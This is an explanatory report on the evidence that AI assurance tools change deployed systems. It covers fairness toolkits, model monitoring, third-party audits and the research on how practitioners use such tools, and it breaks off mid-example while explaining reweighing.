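# Whether bought-in AI assurance tools change how deployed systems behave

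## AI assurance tools and how to tell whether they change a system

AI assurance is the practice of checking whether an AI system does what its makers or operators claim. For example, an employer that screens job applicants with a model may check whether it passes over women more often than men, and a bank may check whether a credit model from three years ago still predicts who repays. Organisations often bring in help with these checks. An assurance tool is any software or service that is used to check an AI system and comes from outside the team that builds or runs it.

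Demand for such tools has considerable political backing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, lists industry appeals, state laws, federal bills and executive action that favour more outside assessment. It also warns that a badly designed arrangement could protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools as apparently too narrow to change what employers do. That warning raises the question of whether, after a check, there is a measurable difference in what the deployed system outputs, permits or refuses, or in whether anyone uses it.

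### Fairness toolkits

A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures how a model treats different groups and offers methods to reduce the differences. Fairlearn is a free toolkit that began as a Microsoft project in 2018. Its users are data scientists who write Python and have a model or are about to train one. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) lists the inputs as the true answers (who repaid, who did well in the job), the model's predictions, and each person's group. The library splits the data by group, computes the user's chosen measure, such as an error rate, and returns the gaps as differences or ratios.

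Suppose the model is a hiring screen that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who advance, so the rates are 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works against one group. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8; with one fewer woman selected, it would be 0.78. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in EEOC (2024), a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With 100 applicants in each group,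 the 95% confidence interval around the example's ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so chance alone could explain the gap, though it could not if each group had 10,000 applicants.

The rule's official standing is now uncertain. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how US discrimination law may apply to AI hiring tools, but the commission has since decided to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The statute behind the guidelines stays in force, so applicants can still sue over a procedure that screens out one group disproportionately. Anyone can also still calculate the ratio, since it is simple arithmetic.

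Toolkits can also alter a model. One Fairlearn method takes the scores from an existing model and finds a separate cut-off for each group so that, for instance, both groups have the same rate of wrongly rejected candidates. Other methods rework the training data or build a fairness constraint into the training itself. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, count over 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms in IBM's larger free toolkit. It offers so many because no single metric suits every context and a model cannot satisfy all definitions of fairness at once. Somebody therefore has to choose a metric, and the choice can decide whether there is a problem to report. Weerts and colleagues say that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and that the right response is sometimes to argue against deploying it.

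### Monitoring products

The people who keep a model in service use monitoring products, which are software that tracks the running model's inputs, outputs or errors and raises alerts. Fiddler sells one, and its *Getting Started with ML Model Observability* describes three steps for using it: define the model's inputs and outputs, send in the data the model generates in service, then follow the dashboards and alerts. The Lite version listed on Amazon's software marketplace covers one model and half a gigabyte of data a month.

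An alert usually comes from comparing live data with a baseline. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents how this works in its own SageMaker Model Monitor. The software computes statistics on the training data and suggests limits for them. On a schedule that the customer sets, it compares live data with those limits and reports any value outside them as a violation. (New customers can no longer sign up for the service, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, though existing ones can keep it.)

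Monitoring software usually checks for drift, a change over time in a model's input data or in how those inputs relate to the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a bank trained its credit model on applicants in their forties, and a marketing campaign then brings in thousands of students. The age distribution moves outside its limits, and the software sends an alert. The alert does not change the model, which goes on approving and refusing loans as before unless someone who reads the alert intervenes.

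### Third-party evaluations, and who pays for them

A third-party evaluation is a test of a model, system or company by an organisation that did not build it. It is an audit if the evaluator assesses against a stated standard or claim and reports a conclusion. The main argument for using an outside evaluator is that self-assessment tends to be lenient. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the CEO of Humane Intelligence, objected to the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, mentions confidence in safety claims, independence of method and extra expertise as reasons for developers to use outside evaluators.

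*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype for a third-party assurance service. The evaluator uses a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, interviews those people about whether they did it, and grades both the process and the results against a rubric of good practice. The evidence is largely people's accounts of their own work. The client gets a report with recommendations for improving the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to also see model internals, training processes and governance records.

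Under client-pays, the organisation under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. An assessor who reports awkward findings may not get next year's contract, and a client can shop around for a gentler assessor. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay. There are also arguments for client-pays. The client controls access to the system and is usually the only party able to fix it, and managers may listen more readily to an assessor they picked. Whether these benefits outweigh the risks is an empirical question, and there is evidence on it from older audit markets.

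Toolkits and monitoring products, which involve no outside assessor, have a related weakness. The data scientist picks the metric and the operations team sets the alert limits, so the people being checked also decide what counts as a problem.

### From purchase to changed behaviour

Acquiring an assurance tool is the first step in changing how a system behaves. Someone must then use it on that system and produce a finding, meaning a specific problem or result. A person with authority must accept the finding as a reason to act, and a team must then carry out remediation by changing the system, its safeguards or its use. Finally, the change must work on live cases as well as in testing.

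Things can go wrong at every step between installing a tool and changing the deployed system. A team installs a toolkit and never runs it on the production model, or runs it and discovers that nobody recorded applicants' sex. A data scientist finds an impact ratio of 0.7 a week before launch but has no power to delay it. A new cut-off closes the gap for last year's applicants, but the gap returns with this year's. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, lists things an evaluator should look for, including adequate remediation of new risks and internal review by "a sufficiently empowered decisionmaker" with no direct part in the system's development.

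A calculation with invented rates illustrates how the losses add up. In it, "acts on the finding" means both accepting the finding and changing the system.

| Step | Invented rate | Purchases left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation acquires the tool | | 1,000 |
| Organisation uses it | 60% | 600 |
| Use yields a real finding | 50% | 300 |
| Organisation acts on the finding | 40% | 120 |
| The fix works | 70% | 84 |

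About 8% of purchases change a system's behaviour, although no single rate in the table looks alarming. Because the rates multiply, doubling any rate that is 50% or lower doubles the result. Better software mostly helps with use and findings. If every buyer used the tool and every use produced a real finding, 28% of purchases would change behaviour, and all the remaining losses would come from the organisation and its fixes.

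The arithmetic is cruder than it looks, and anyone tempted to fill in real rates should be careful. Each rate applies only to the cases that survived the step before. Organisations that actually use a tool are probably keener than average to act on what they find, so a usage rate from a survey of banks and a repair rate from a handful of enthusiastic hospitals do not multiply into anything meaningful. The table also assumes one finding per purchase. If each use that turned anything up produced five findings, and each had its own independent 28% chance of leading to a working fix, at least one fix would work in about 24% of purchases. (Independence is generous, since a firm that ignores one finding may well ignore the rest.)

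The other 916 purchases were not all wasted. Sometimes a tool finds nothing because nothing is wrong, and then the system should stay as it is. The table also leaves out changes in behaviour that happen before an audit. A company that knows an auditor is coming may fix the obvious problems first, and those problems then won't appear in the audit report.

### What a study can measure

Research on assurance tools measures four different things that are often confused. Adoption is whether organisations have the tool, measured by downloads, licences, contracts and survey answers. Activity is what happens when they use it, such as reports, alerts and test runs. Remediation is the changes people make in response to findings. Outcomes are what the deployed system does afterwards, for example whether the impact ratio among real applicants rose and stayed up. Only outcomes show for certain that behaviour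 changed, unless an organisation withdraws the system, in which case the remediation is itself the behaviour change.

Adoption and activity are by far the easiest to count, but neither is a substitute for measuring remediation or outcomes. With the invented rates above, a study of adoption would record 1,000 successes, while a study of outcomes would record 84. A fixed discount would correct for this only if the rates were known and stable from one organisation to the next, and there is no reason to expect either.

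A tool's activity can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, an operations team that is tired of alerts might widen the limits on its monitoring product and see alerts fall by half. The same drop could occur if the team had repaired the model or if the software had stopped receiving data, so the cause can't be determined from the alert count alone. The number of findings in an audit likewise depends on how widely the auditor was allowed to look.

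Remediation is better evidence, but changing the code does not necessarily change what happens to people. Because a model cannot meet every definition of fairness at once, a fix that evens out selection rates across groups may create a gap in error rates. A study that tracks only the metric the team was trying to improve would miss that gap.

Even good data on outcomes may not show whether the tool caused a change. Systems also improve for other reasons, such as a new version from the vendor, scheduled retraining on fresher data, alarm on the board after a newspaper story, or a shift in the mix of applicants. Organisations also tend to seek help after a period of poor results, and results often recover without it. In the hiring example, with 100 men and 100 women a year, a rise in the impact ratio from 0.8 before an audit to 0.9 after it could easily be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison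 can also miss a real effect. If comparable systems were getting worse while the checked one held steady, the tool may have worked even though the comparison shows no change.

A persuasive study needs some estimate of what would have happened without the tool. Random assignment provides one, and so does a comparison with similar systems that nobody checked. If neither is available, dated records that link a particular finding to a particular change, followed by a measured effect, are much stronger evidence than two measurements of the system taken a year apart.

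### The case for documentation

Much of what assurance tools produce is documentation, which has value even if the system does not change straight away. Critics tend to treat it as second best. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, worry that it could decay into "a checkbox exercise".

Records of how a system affects different groups let other people hold an organisation to account. A woman who suspects that a hiring screen is biased knows only about her own application. If the employer has kept selection rates by sex, a court or regulator can examine them. The EEOC guidelines tell employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by race, sex and ethnic group, and to have those records available for inspection. If an employer has failed to keep the data and a group is under-represented in the job, enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact from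 the failure. This applies only as long as the guidelines last, and the commission proposes to drop the record-keeping requirement too.

The benefit may also come late. A file that changes nothing in its first year can be the deciding evidence in a lawsuit four years later, but a twelve-month study of the system would have rated it useless. Investors and insurers can use records to decide whether to back a company. Researchers also need records, because they can't show that anything changed after a check without a measurement from before it.

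All this works only if someone outside the organisation can obtain the record, understand it and act on it. Brundage and colleagues note that many details about advanced AI systems are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, and that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. Organisations also have reasons to keep a record to themselves. The advice to employers in the National Law Review is to keep collecting and analysing workforce data after the federal guidelines end, and to do so under attorney-client privilege. An employer that follows this advice may make better decisions and will be better prepared to defend itself, but a rejected applicant will probably never see the analysis.

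## Fairness toolkits in use: interviews, surveys and code records

Tests published by researchers and toolkit makers are one place to look for evidence of whether fairness toolkits change deployed systems. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss such tests. Most of the tests examined whether people could use a tool, and hardly any examined whether it made a difference.

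### What the published tests measure

Besides fairness toolkits, the review counted checklists, documentation templates and workshop guides as responsible-AI tools if they helped people deal with ethical issues in developing or deploying an AI system. In late 2022 Berman and colleagues collected 243 candidates from earlier reviews and a large database of computing research. They discarded 98, mostly because the entry was too abstract to use (a set of principles), too narrow (a single algorithm) or not a tool. From the remaining 145 they picked 27 with a wide mix of types, makers and stages of development, along with the 37 publications about them. Ten of the 27 were software toolkits.

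One of the three authors extracted passages about evaluation, two sorted them into themes over several rounds, and all three agreed on the final themes. The main theme was usability, meaning how easily the intended users can work with a tool. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes the result its makers want, such as a change in how a team builds its systems. Two of those four studied "initial effectiveness", and in both cases the tool was a workshop guide, not software that measures a model.

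Typically the researchers found a few participants through their own contacts and had each work alone with the tool on a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. Such a session can reveal a confusing chart or a missing instruction, but not what happens when a data scientist takes the result to a manager who wants to launch soon. Berman and colleagues also see a possible conflict of aims. Developers try to fit their tools into existing ways of working so that busy people will use them, but responsible-AI tools are needed because those ways aren't good enough.

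The authors chose the 27 tools for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for responsible-AI tools in general. They looked only at public documents, and a company may have better evidence in its files, though a customer choosing a tool can't see those either. All three authors worked in industry research and had experience developing such tools, so they had little reason to make the record look worse than it was.

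Later reviews had similar results. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, searched more widely and kept 226 tools. They found mention of the creators checking usability or effectiveness for only 36.3% of the tools (about 82), even though they counted hypothetical case studies as checks. Because the figure combines usability with effectiveness, the share of tools with evidence of an actual effect is presumably much lower.

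Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners that came out between 2019 and August 2025. They are more upbeat about adoption: companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines, and responsible-AI work has become more professional. Practitioners still lack training, support from their organisations and tools that suit their particular application. The review also shows how researchers came to know all this. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, while only two ran controlled experiments. (The reviewers left out tests of algorithms that involved no practitioners, so the count has no bearing on how well mitigation methods perform on benchmark data.)

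### Watching people use a toolkit

People may not describe their own work accurately in an interview. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, partly avoided this problem by watching practitioners use toolkits. The eleven participants had all run into fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each first spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools would need extra tutoring. Then, in an hour-long session, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to assess and improve their model with it while thinking aloud.

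Most of them copied code from the tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to reason through the implications of choosing a particular metric or sensitive feature (a characteristic, such as sex, that defines the groups to compare). Programmers commonly copy example code when they start using a new library, usually without harm, but a fairness toolkit's example already contains someone else's decision about which groups to compare and on what measure. A metric chosen for an example about loans may be poorly suited to deciding who should get a tutor.

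Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This is a well-known mistake, because other columns can stand in for the missing one. For example, a hiring model without a column for sex can still use career breaks as a proxy for it. None of the seven considered that possibility. A team that deletes the column altogether also can no longer compare the groups to check whether the model is fair.

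The toolkits also affected which type of model participants built, which the toolkit makers probably didn't intend. Seven participants had set up the task as regression, which predicts a number such as a grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts pupils into categories, after seeing that both toolkits supported it better. One participant objected that the toolkit's functions shouldn't decide the type of model or problem.

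The 11 participants were using a toolkit for the first time and with limited time, so the study probably shows it close to its worst. But 41 people had answered the recruitment message, and those who completed the study may have been keener than average. Participants who looked for shortcuts said they would do the same in their daily work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness issue.

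In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied 30 practitioners. Twenty had already worked with Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. All of them talked through how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting how heavily people would use medical services.

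On the first task, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. On the second, they discussed how the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and began to suggest remedies. But six of the ten also took the toolkit at face value, either running every metric it offered without asking which ones suited the problem, or declaring the model satisfactory once some arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. Four of the nine participants with somewhat more experience of fairness work did the same, as did two of the eleven with the most.

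The answer to the title's question is a qualified yes, mainly for beginners. The decline with experience could mean that practice teaches people to be sceptical, or that sceptical people stay in the field. Balayn and colleagues suspect that the type of experience matters more than the amount. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to fit the use case, whereas half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at all the metrics without considering what they meant.

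It is harder to say how much of the newcomers' progress came from the toolkit. No comparison group did the second task without a tutorial, and an interviewer had questioned the newcomers about algorithmic harms before that task. One newcomer credited that conversation more than the toolkit.

### Who adopts toolkits, and what the code shows

Practitioners in these sessions used a toolkit because a researcher gave them one. In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) investigated why people choose to use one. They surveyed 181 software practitioners through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Respondents rated statements about toolkits on seven-point scales and reported how often they used one, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers.

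The belief that toolkits work was the best predictor of intending to use one. Its standardised coefficient was 0.47, meaning that a respondent one standard deviation higher on that belief scored about half a standard deviation higher on intention, with the other factors held constant. Habit was the best predictor of reported use, with a coefficient of 0.54, compared with 0.16 for intention. Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and organisational support made no statistically significant difference.

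The finding about habit is close to circular. Someone who uses a toolkit every week will naturally agree that using it has become a habit, so the two answers may measure much the same thing. Voria and colleagues also gave priority to people who already knew toolkits well. People whose employers had never given them access to one were therefore unlikely to take part, which may be why organisational support seemed not to matter. For the same reason, we can't use the survey to estimate what share of practitioners use toolkits.

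Code records avoid the problem of self-reporting. In March 2025, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that import any of seven fairness toolkits (*Fairness Set and Forgotten*, 2025). They sorted the 1,096 candidates by hand. Nearly half were teaching material or code for reproducing research papers, and others were fairness tools themselves. Only 31 looked like projects to build or apply a particular model, and 20 remained after the researchers removed copies and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or example snippets.

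In the latest versions of those 20 projects, the researchers counted 106 calls to toolkit functions. Of these, 99 measured or displayed bias and seven tried to reduce it. Developers usually added the measuring code early and kept it for a median of about 620 days. Only four projects added mitigation code, typically a year or two later, and it lasted a median of 140 days. Cannavale and colleagues call this a "set-and-forget" pattern and conclude that developers treat fairness as something to check once.

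The counts are informative, but the sample only weakly supports that conclusion. KServe, a platform for running models, has over 4,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, and none of the other 19 projects has more than two. In 17 of the 20, less than a year passed between the first and last recorded change, so a typical life of 620 days must come from a few longer-lived projects. Eight projects were last changed between 9 and 17 December 2024, which looks like the end of a university term, and one of them has "Fall2024-G9" in its name. If several of these are student assignments, work on them stopped because the course ended, not because anyone forgot about fairness.

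A low count of mitigation calls is also ambiguous, because the metrics may have shown no gap worth fixing, or a team may have closed a gap by collecting better data, which doesn't require a mitigation algorithm.

The search also missed toolkit functions that a programmer had renamed on import or that the code called indirectly. It covered only Python code on GitHub, and it would have missed a team that wrote its own fairness check. Above all, it covered only public code, and companies tend to keep their hiring screens and credit models private.

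Commercial platforms are another gap in the evidence. Some companies build models with AutoML software that automates much of the work and includes fairness charts. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) compares such tools for use in human resources. It reports that products with a graphical interface, such as Dataiku and DataRobot, gave more structured support for fairness than tools that require users to write code, but that the features were fragmented across the market. Technical problems also limit uptake of the free tools. *Bita* (2025), a paper on a conversational assistant for fairness testing, lists broken dependencies, thin documentation and the assumption that users are machine-learning experts.

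Fairness is harder to test in language-model applications. The practitioners whom Deng and Balayn observed in 2022 or earlier were working with tables of data about pupils and patients. A chatbot that answers job applicants' questions produces text, so somebody must decide what counts as a worse answer and label a sample before calculating a selection rate. Specialised tools for testing language systems exist, but according to *Bita* most fairness-testing tools handle only narrow types of problem, such as sorting cases into two classes. If most practitioners copied their metric from a tutorial when the output was a simple prediction, there is little reason to expect them to choose more carefully when they must also define what to measure. This is a guess, because neither study gave anyone a language model to test.

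### Obstacles inside the organisation

Missing demographic data is one obstacle that may stop even a careful user with a working toolkit, though the direct evidence for it is slight. In the 2022 sessions, a data scientist at a retailer in Sweden remarked that datasets there don't commonly include race. But Deng and colleagues had given every participant a dataset that already had demographic columns, so the sessions were unlikely to show how often such columns are missing. The problem may well be more common than a single remark suggests.

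Organisations also lack an agreed fairness metric. One respondent to the 2022 survey complained that most toolkits' metrics were too complicated to explain to business colleagues. Unless the organisation agrees on a metric beforehand, a team under pressure can run every metric and report whichever looks best. A defined process for fairness might prevent this, but only five of the 31 survey respondents to whom the question applied said their organisation had one, while 15 said it had none and 11 weren't sure.

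Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues often said that they could point out harms, but that whoever had requested the model had the final say on deployment. They disagreed about who should be responsible, naming developers, the people requesting the model, senior managers and an ethics committee. Some volunteered to work on fairness inside their own companies because nobody had given them time for it. One participant thought that altering a model's outputs to even up the groups could harm the company's reputation, because admitting to it in public could look like admitting to adding bias.

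This seems to contradict Voria and colleagues' finding that organisational support made no significant difference, but their sample was biased and the two studies looked at different stages. In their survey, Voria and colleagues asked whether people had the resources to use a toolkit and whether they used it. The interviews were partly about what happens after a toolkit has produced a result. A data scientist can run Fairlearn every week out of habit but have no power to delay a release.

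A better toolkit could warn users against deleting the column for sex, or require them to give a reason for choosing a metric before running it, but it can't give them authority over a launch date. In the 2022 survey, 22 of 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. If they are right, a manager or customer who insists on seeing the results might have more effect than adding features or metrics to the toolkit.

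### What toolkits get people to notice

There is decent evidence that toolkits change what people notice and talk about. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, one newcomer realised after the tutorial that bias could come from places other than the dataset. Experienced participants used toolkits to speed up their work and to explain problems to colleagues who couldn't read code. In the 2022 sessions, several participants valued a dashboard that Fairlearn then offered for showing a gap to people outside engineering. In a survey by Deng and colleagues, 32 of 39 respondents said they might explore a toolkit to learn more about fairness concepts.

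Most of these people had used a toolkit only briefly or described their work from memory. By 2022, a development team at a multinational technology company had been using one every day for years. Six members said in interviews that the toolkit sometimes flagged bias in models they had thought were fine, and that an alert made them stop and discuss what to do. Using it had added checkpoints to their development process, and one member likened it to company compliance rules. The team still had to make the hard decisions, choosing a definition of fairness for each project and setting up the toolkit to match. Members also complained of too little time, since removing a bias often meant collecting more data.

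This is the most encouraging account of a toolkit in regular use, and it suggests that first-time users' shallow behaviour needn't last. But it comes from six people whose team sells AI systems and advises clients on using them responsibly, so they had reason to speak well of their own process. The interviews also came without before-and-after figures for any model.

### From the notebook to the deployed model

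None of these studies followed the outputs of a deployed model. Participants in the 2022 sessions built models to allocate tutoring, but the models were not used to assign tutors to real pupils. The hospital models in the study by Balayn and colleagues were never used in a hospital. Voria and colleagues asked people how often they used toolkits, but not what happened to their systems. Cannavale and colleagues read code without running it, so they could see that a project calculated a metric, but not its value or whether anyone acted on it.

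Careful use of a fairness toolkit may not make the deployed system fairer. Someone who copies a mitigation routine from a tutorial without understanding it might still narrow a gap between groups in the system's results, while a thoughtful team might debate metrics for a month and then release the model unchanged. The team did better by the standards of the interview studies, but the copier might have done more good for the people the model is used to assess.

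## Experiments on tools and the people who use them

In a randomised field experiment reported in *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same task under different conditions and scored how fair their models were.

### One assignment, four sets of conditions

Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from biographical details on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. Together the algorithms made 8.2 million predictions. The data came from an international survey of adult skills that included a standardised test, so the researchers knew people's actual scores.

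Most of the engineers attended a machine-learning bootcamp at a university and did the task as graded homework. They had an average of 1.2 years of work experience. The other 60 were freelancers from an online platform, with an average of 3.9 years of experience.

Chance decided which of four groups an engineer joined:

- The control group got biased training data and no help.
- The representative-data group got training data without that bias.
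- The reminder group got the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The guidance group got the biased data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for the bias.

The bias came from sample selection, because the people in the data were not typical of those the algorithm had to assess. In the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe a sample skewed against women, made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. They planned to randomise students' incentives within every group, with two pass marks for accuracy and two amounts of extra credit for passing. Freelancers were to compete for prizes and bonuses, also based on accuracy.

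The researchers measured bias in two ways. They compared predictions with people's real scores, and they fed each algorithm pairs of candidates who were identical except for sex. Suppose a woman scored 280 on the test, and an algorithm predicts 265 for her but 272 for an otherwise identical man. Her prediction is 15 points below her real score, and the gap between the pair is seven points. An algorithm that ignores the sex column would show no gap between the pair, even if it marked women down through a proxy. Comparing predictions with real scores can detect that bias, because the predictions would fall further below real scores for women than for men.

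### What changed the algorithms

Training data had the largest effect. Engineers with representative data built less biased algorithms, and one-third of the benefit came from the engineers working longer and responding more strongly to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues think this is because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

That one-third is the only effect size in the four-page paper, which gives just the direction of its other effects. It shows that biased data did more harm than biased programmers, but not how many points of bias each treatment removed.

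The simple reminder made algorithms more accurate, mostly by reducing variance rather than bias. Average squared error is the sum of squared bias (how far predictions are off on average) and variance (how widely they scatter around their own average). For example, without a reminder, two engineers might predict 250 and 290 for the woman who got 280. Their average is 270, so the bias is −10. The squared errors are 900 and 100, with a mean of 500, of which 100 is squared bias and 400 is variance. With a reminder, they might predict 265 and 275. The mean squared error falls to 125, but the average prediction is still 10 points too low. If every algorithm underpredicts women's scores by the same amount, making the algorithms more consistent doesn't reduce that bias.

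Technical guidance had mixed results. Programmers who understood the paper on selection bias reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and the guidance group's algorithms ended up worse than those of programmers who got only the reminder. Programmers were assigned to the groups at random, but who understood the paper was not randomised, and those who did might well have built better models without it.

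Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased code if they were female, belonged to a minority, or showed less implicit bias on a psychological test. But only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in their code. Programmers of the same sex, particularly men, tended to produce algorithms with similar prediction errors, so averaging a man's algorithm with a woman's improved predictions more than averaging two men's.

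### How far the experiment carries over

This experiment is better evidence than most of the interview studies because participants had real grades or money at stake, and the researchers scored finished algorithms instead of asking people what they would do. But no participant had a launch date to meet or a manager hoping for a particular result, and most were students or recent graduates. The researchers had registered a plan to recruit 200 professional developers, over three times as many as took part.

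A more basic difference is that the engineers earned rewards for accurate predictions about a representative population, so correcting the bias was in their interest. An employer usually has performance data only for the people it hired. If it scores a new hiring model by how well it matches past hiring decisions, a model that repeats old prejudices will look accurate, and stronger incentives to score well could make the problem worse.

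The importance of training data probably carries over to working engineers, because professional experience can't supply information about people who are missing from the data. It's less clear that most working engineers would ignore technical guidance. A specialist team could spend a week on a paper that a student skims before a deadline, but a team rushing to ship a product might not open it.

### Documentation and what engineers do with it

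A datasheet accompanies a dataset and describes who is in it, how its makers collected it and what it is unsuitable for. It is meant to help engineers notice problems before they train a model. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) divides engineers' ethical sensitivity into noticing, analysing and acting on the parts of their work that affect society. A datasheet could easily help engineers notice a problem without leading them to act on it.

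The reminder in the Cowgill experiment resembles the warning at the top of a datasheet, and the guidance paper resembles instructions for dealing with the problem. If those results carry over to datasheets, a warning alone might make engineers more careful without removing much bias, while instructions would help the minority who follow them. They may not carry over, because a real datasheet describes the particular dataset, and "This sample contains few women with high scores" is easier to act on than a general reminder about bias.

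A proper test would give engineers the same dataset, randomly assign some of them a datasheet, and score their models as well as their comments. Counting comments alone would favour the datasheet, because people tend to mention what they have just read.

### Trusting the charts

Assurance tools often present results as charts, which people can misread. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied interpretability tools, software that shows how a model's inputs influence its predictions. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model, one of two interpretability tools and a tutorial, and asked questions designed to expose six common problems. The researchers had planted several problems in the data, which were US census records from 1994. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at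 that age.

The 11 participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. Only four noticed a problem with the ages, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike at age 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

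Kaur and colleagues then ran a randomised survey with 197 people who had experience of machine learning. About half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People with the scrambled charts had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they didn't rate it significantly less ready for deployment or voice suspicions significantly more often. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model as more ready than not.

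One of the two tools was also easier to read, in that people who used it answered more questions about the charts correctly. That made no significant difference to their deployment ratings either. A survey of this size could have missed a small effect, but the result is a reason to doubt that clearer charts will stop bad launches. Respondents who read the charts more accurately did give lower ratings, as did those with more experience, but this is a correlation, and those people may just be more cautious.

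The survey took about 44 minutes, and respondents faced no consequences for approving a bad model. A data scientist at work would usually know the data better and have colleagues to point out mistakes, but would often be under pressure to launch. It is hard to say which matters more, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how many professionals would deploy a flawed model. The gap between doubting a model and being unwilling to deploy it seems more likely to persist at work, where holding back a model has drawbacks.

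*Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) is more positive about the influence of tools. It put 20 practitioners in a simulated scenario where they used fairness toolkits to make critical decisions. Based on surveys and interviews, it concludes that toolkits are "incredibly impactful" on decision-making, although their presentation of fairness results needs much improvement. But a toolkit could persuade someone to reject a discriminatory model or, if they picked an unsuitable metric, to approve it. The simulation also leaves out disagreements over who has the final say on deployment.

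### Which results people check

People may look less hard for mistakes when a result is what they expected. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Applicants did a coding task in which it was easy to make a simple error, and chance determined whether that error would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. They were 20% more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected.

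The same thing could happen with a fairness check, though Ferman and Finamor did not study assurance tools. If a data scientist mixes up the group labels and the toolkit reports an impact ratio of 0.97, a team that believes its model is fair may accept the figure, whereas a ratio of 0.6 would prompt someone to look for a bug. The undetected mistakes would then mostly be ones that make the model look fair. Since the applicants were competing for real jobs, lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the errors they missed, but working teams often have someone else review their code.

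*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) reports an experiment in which people acted as managers deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring and lending. Arguments that bias in AI is unavoidable led them to abandon the AI in favour of human review. Dropping a system changes behaviour but does not necessarily improve it, because the human reviewers may be more biased than the software. An assurance report that lists a model's flaws without measuring the existing process could lead a real manager to replace a system with more biased reviewers. The choices in the experiment were hypothetical, though, and cancelling a system that a company already depends on is far more expensive.

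### How reweighing works

All these experiments depend on how people behave. Mitigation algorithms raise the more technical question of whether the method works even when someone applies it correctly. Reweighing, one of the methods in AI Fairness 360, is simple enough to do by hand. It gives each person in the training data a weight, chosen so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data.

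Suppose a company trains a hiring model on 100 past applicants, 60 men and 40 women. The company hired 36 of the men (60%) and 12 of the women (30%), for a total of 48 people hired and 52 rejected.

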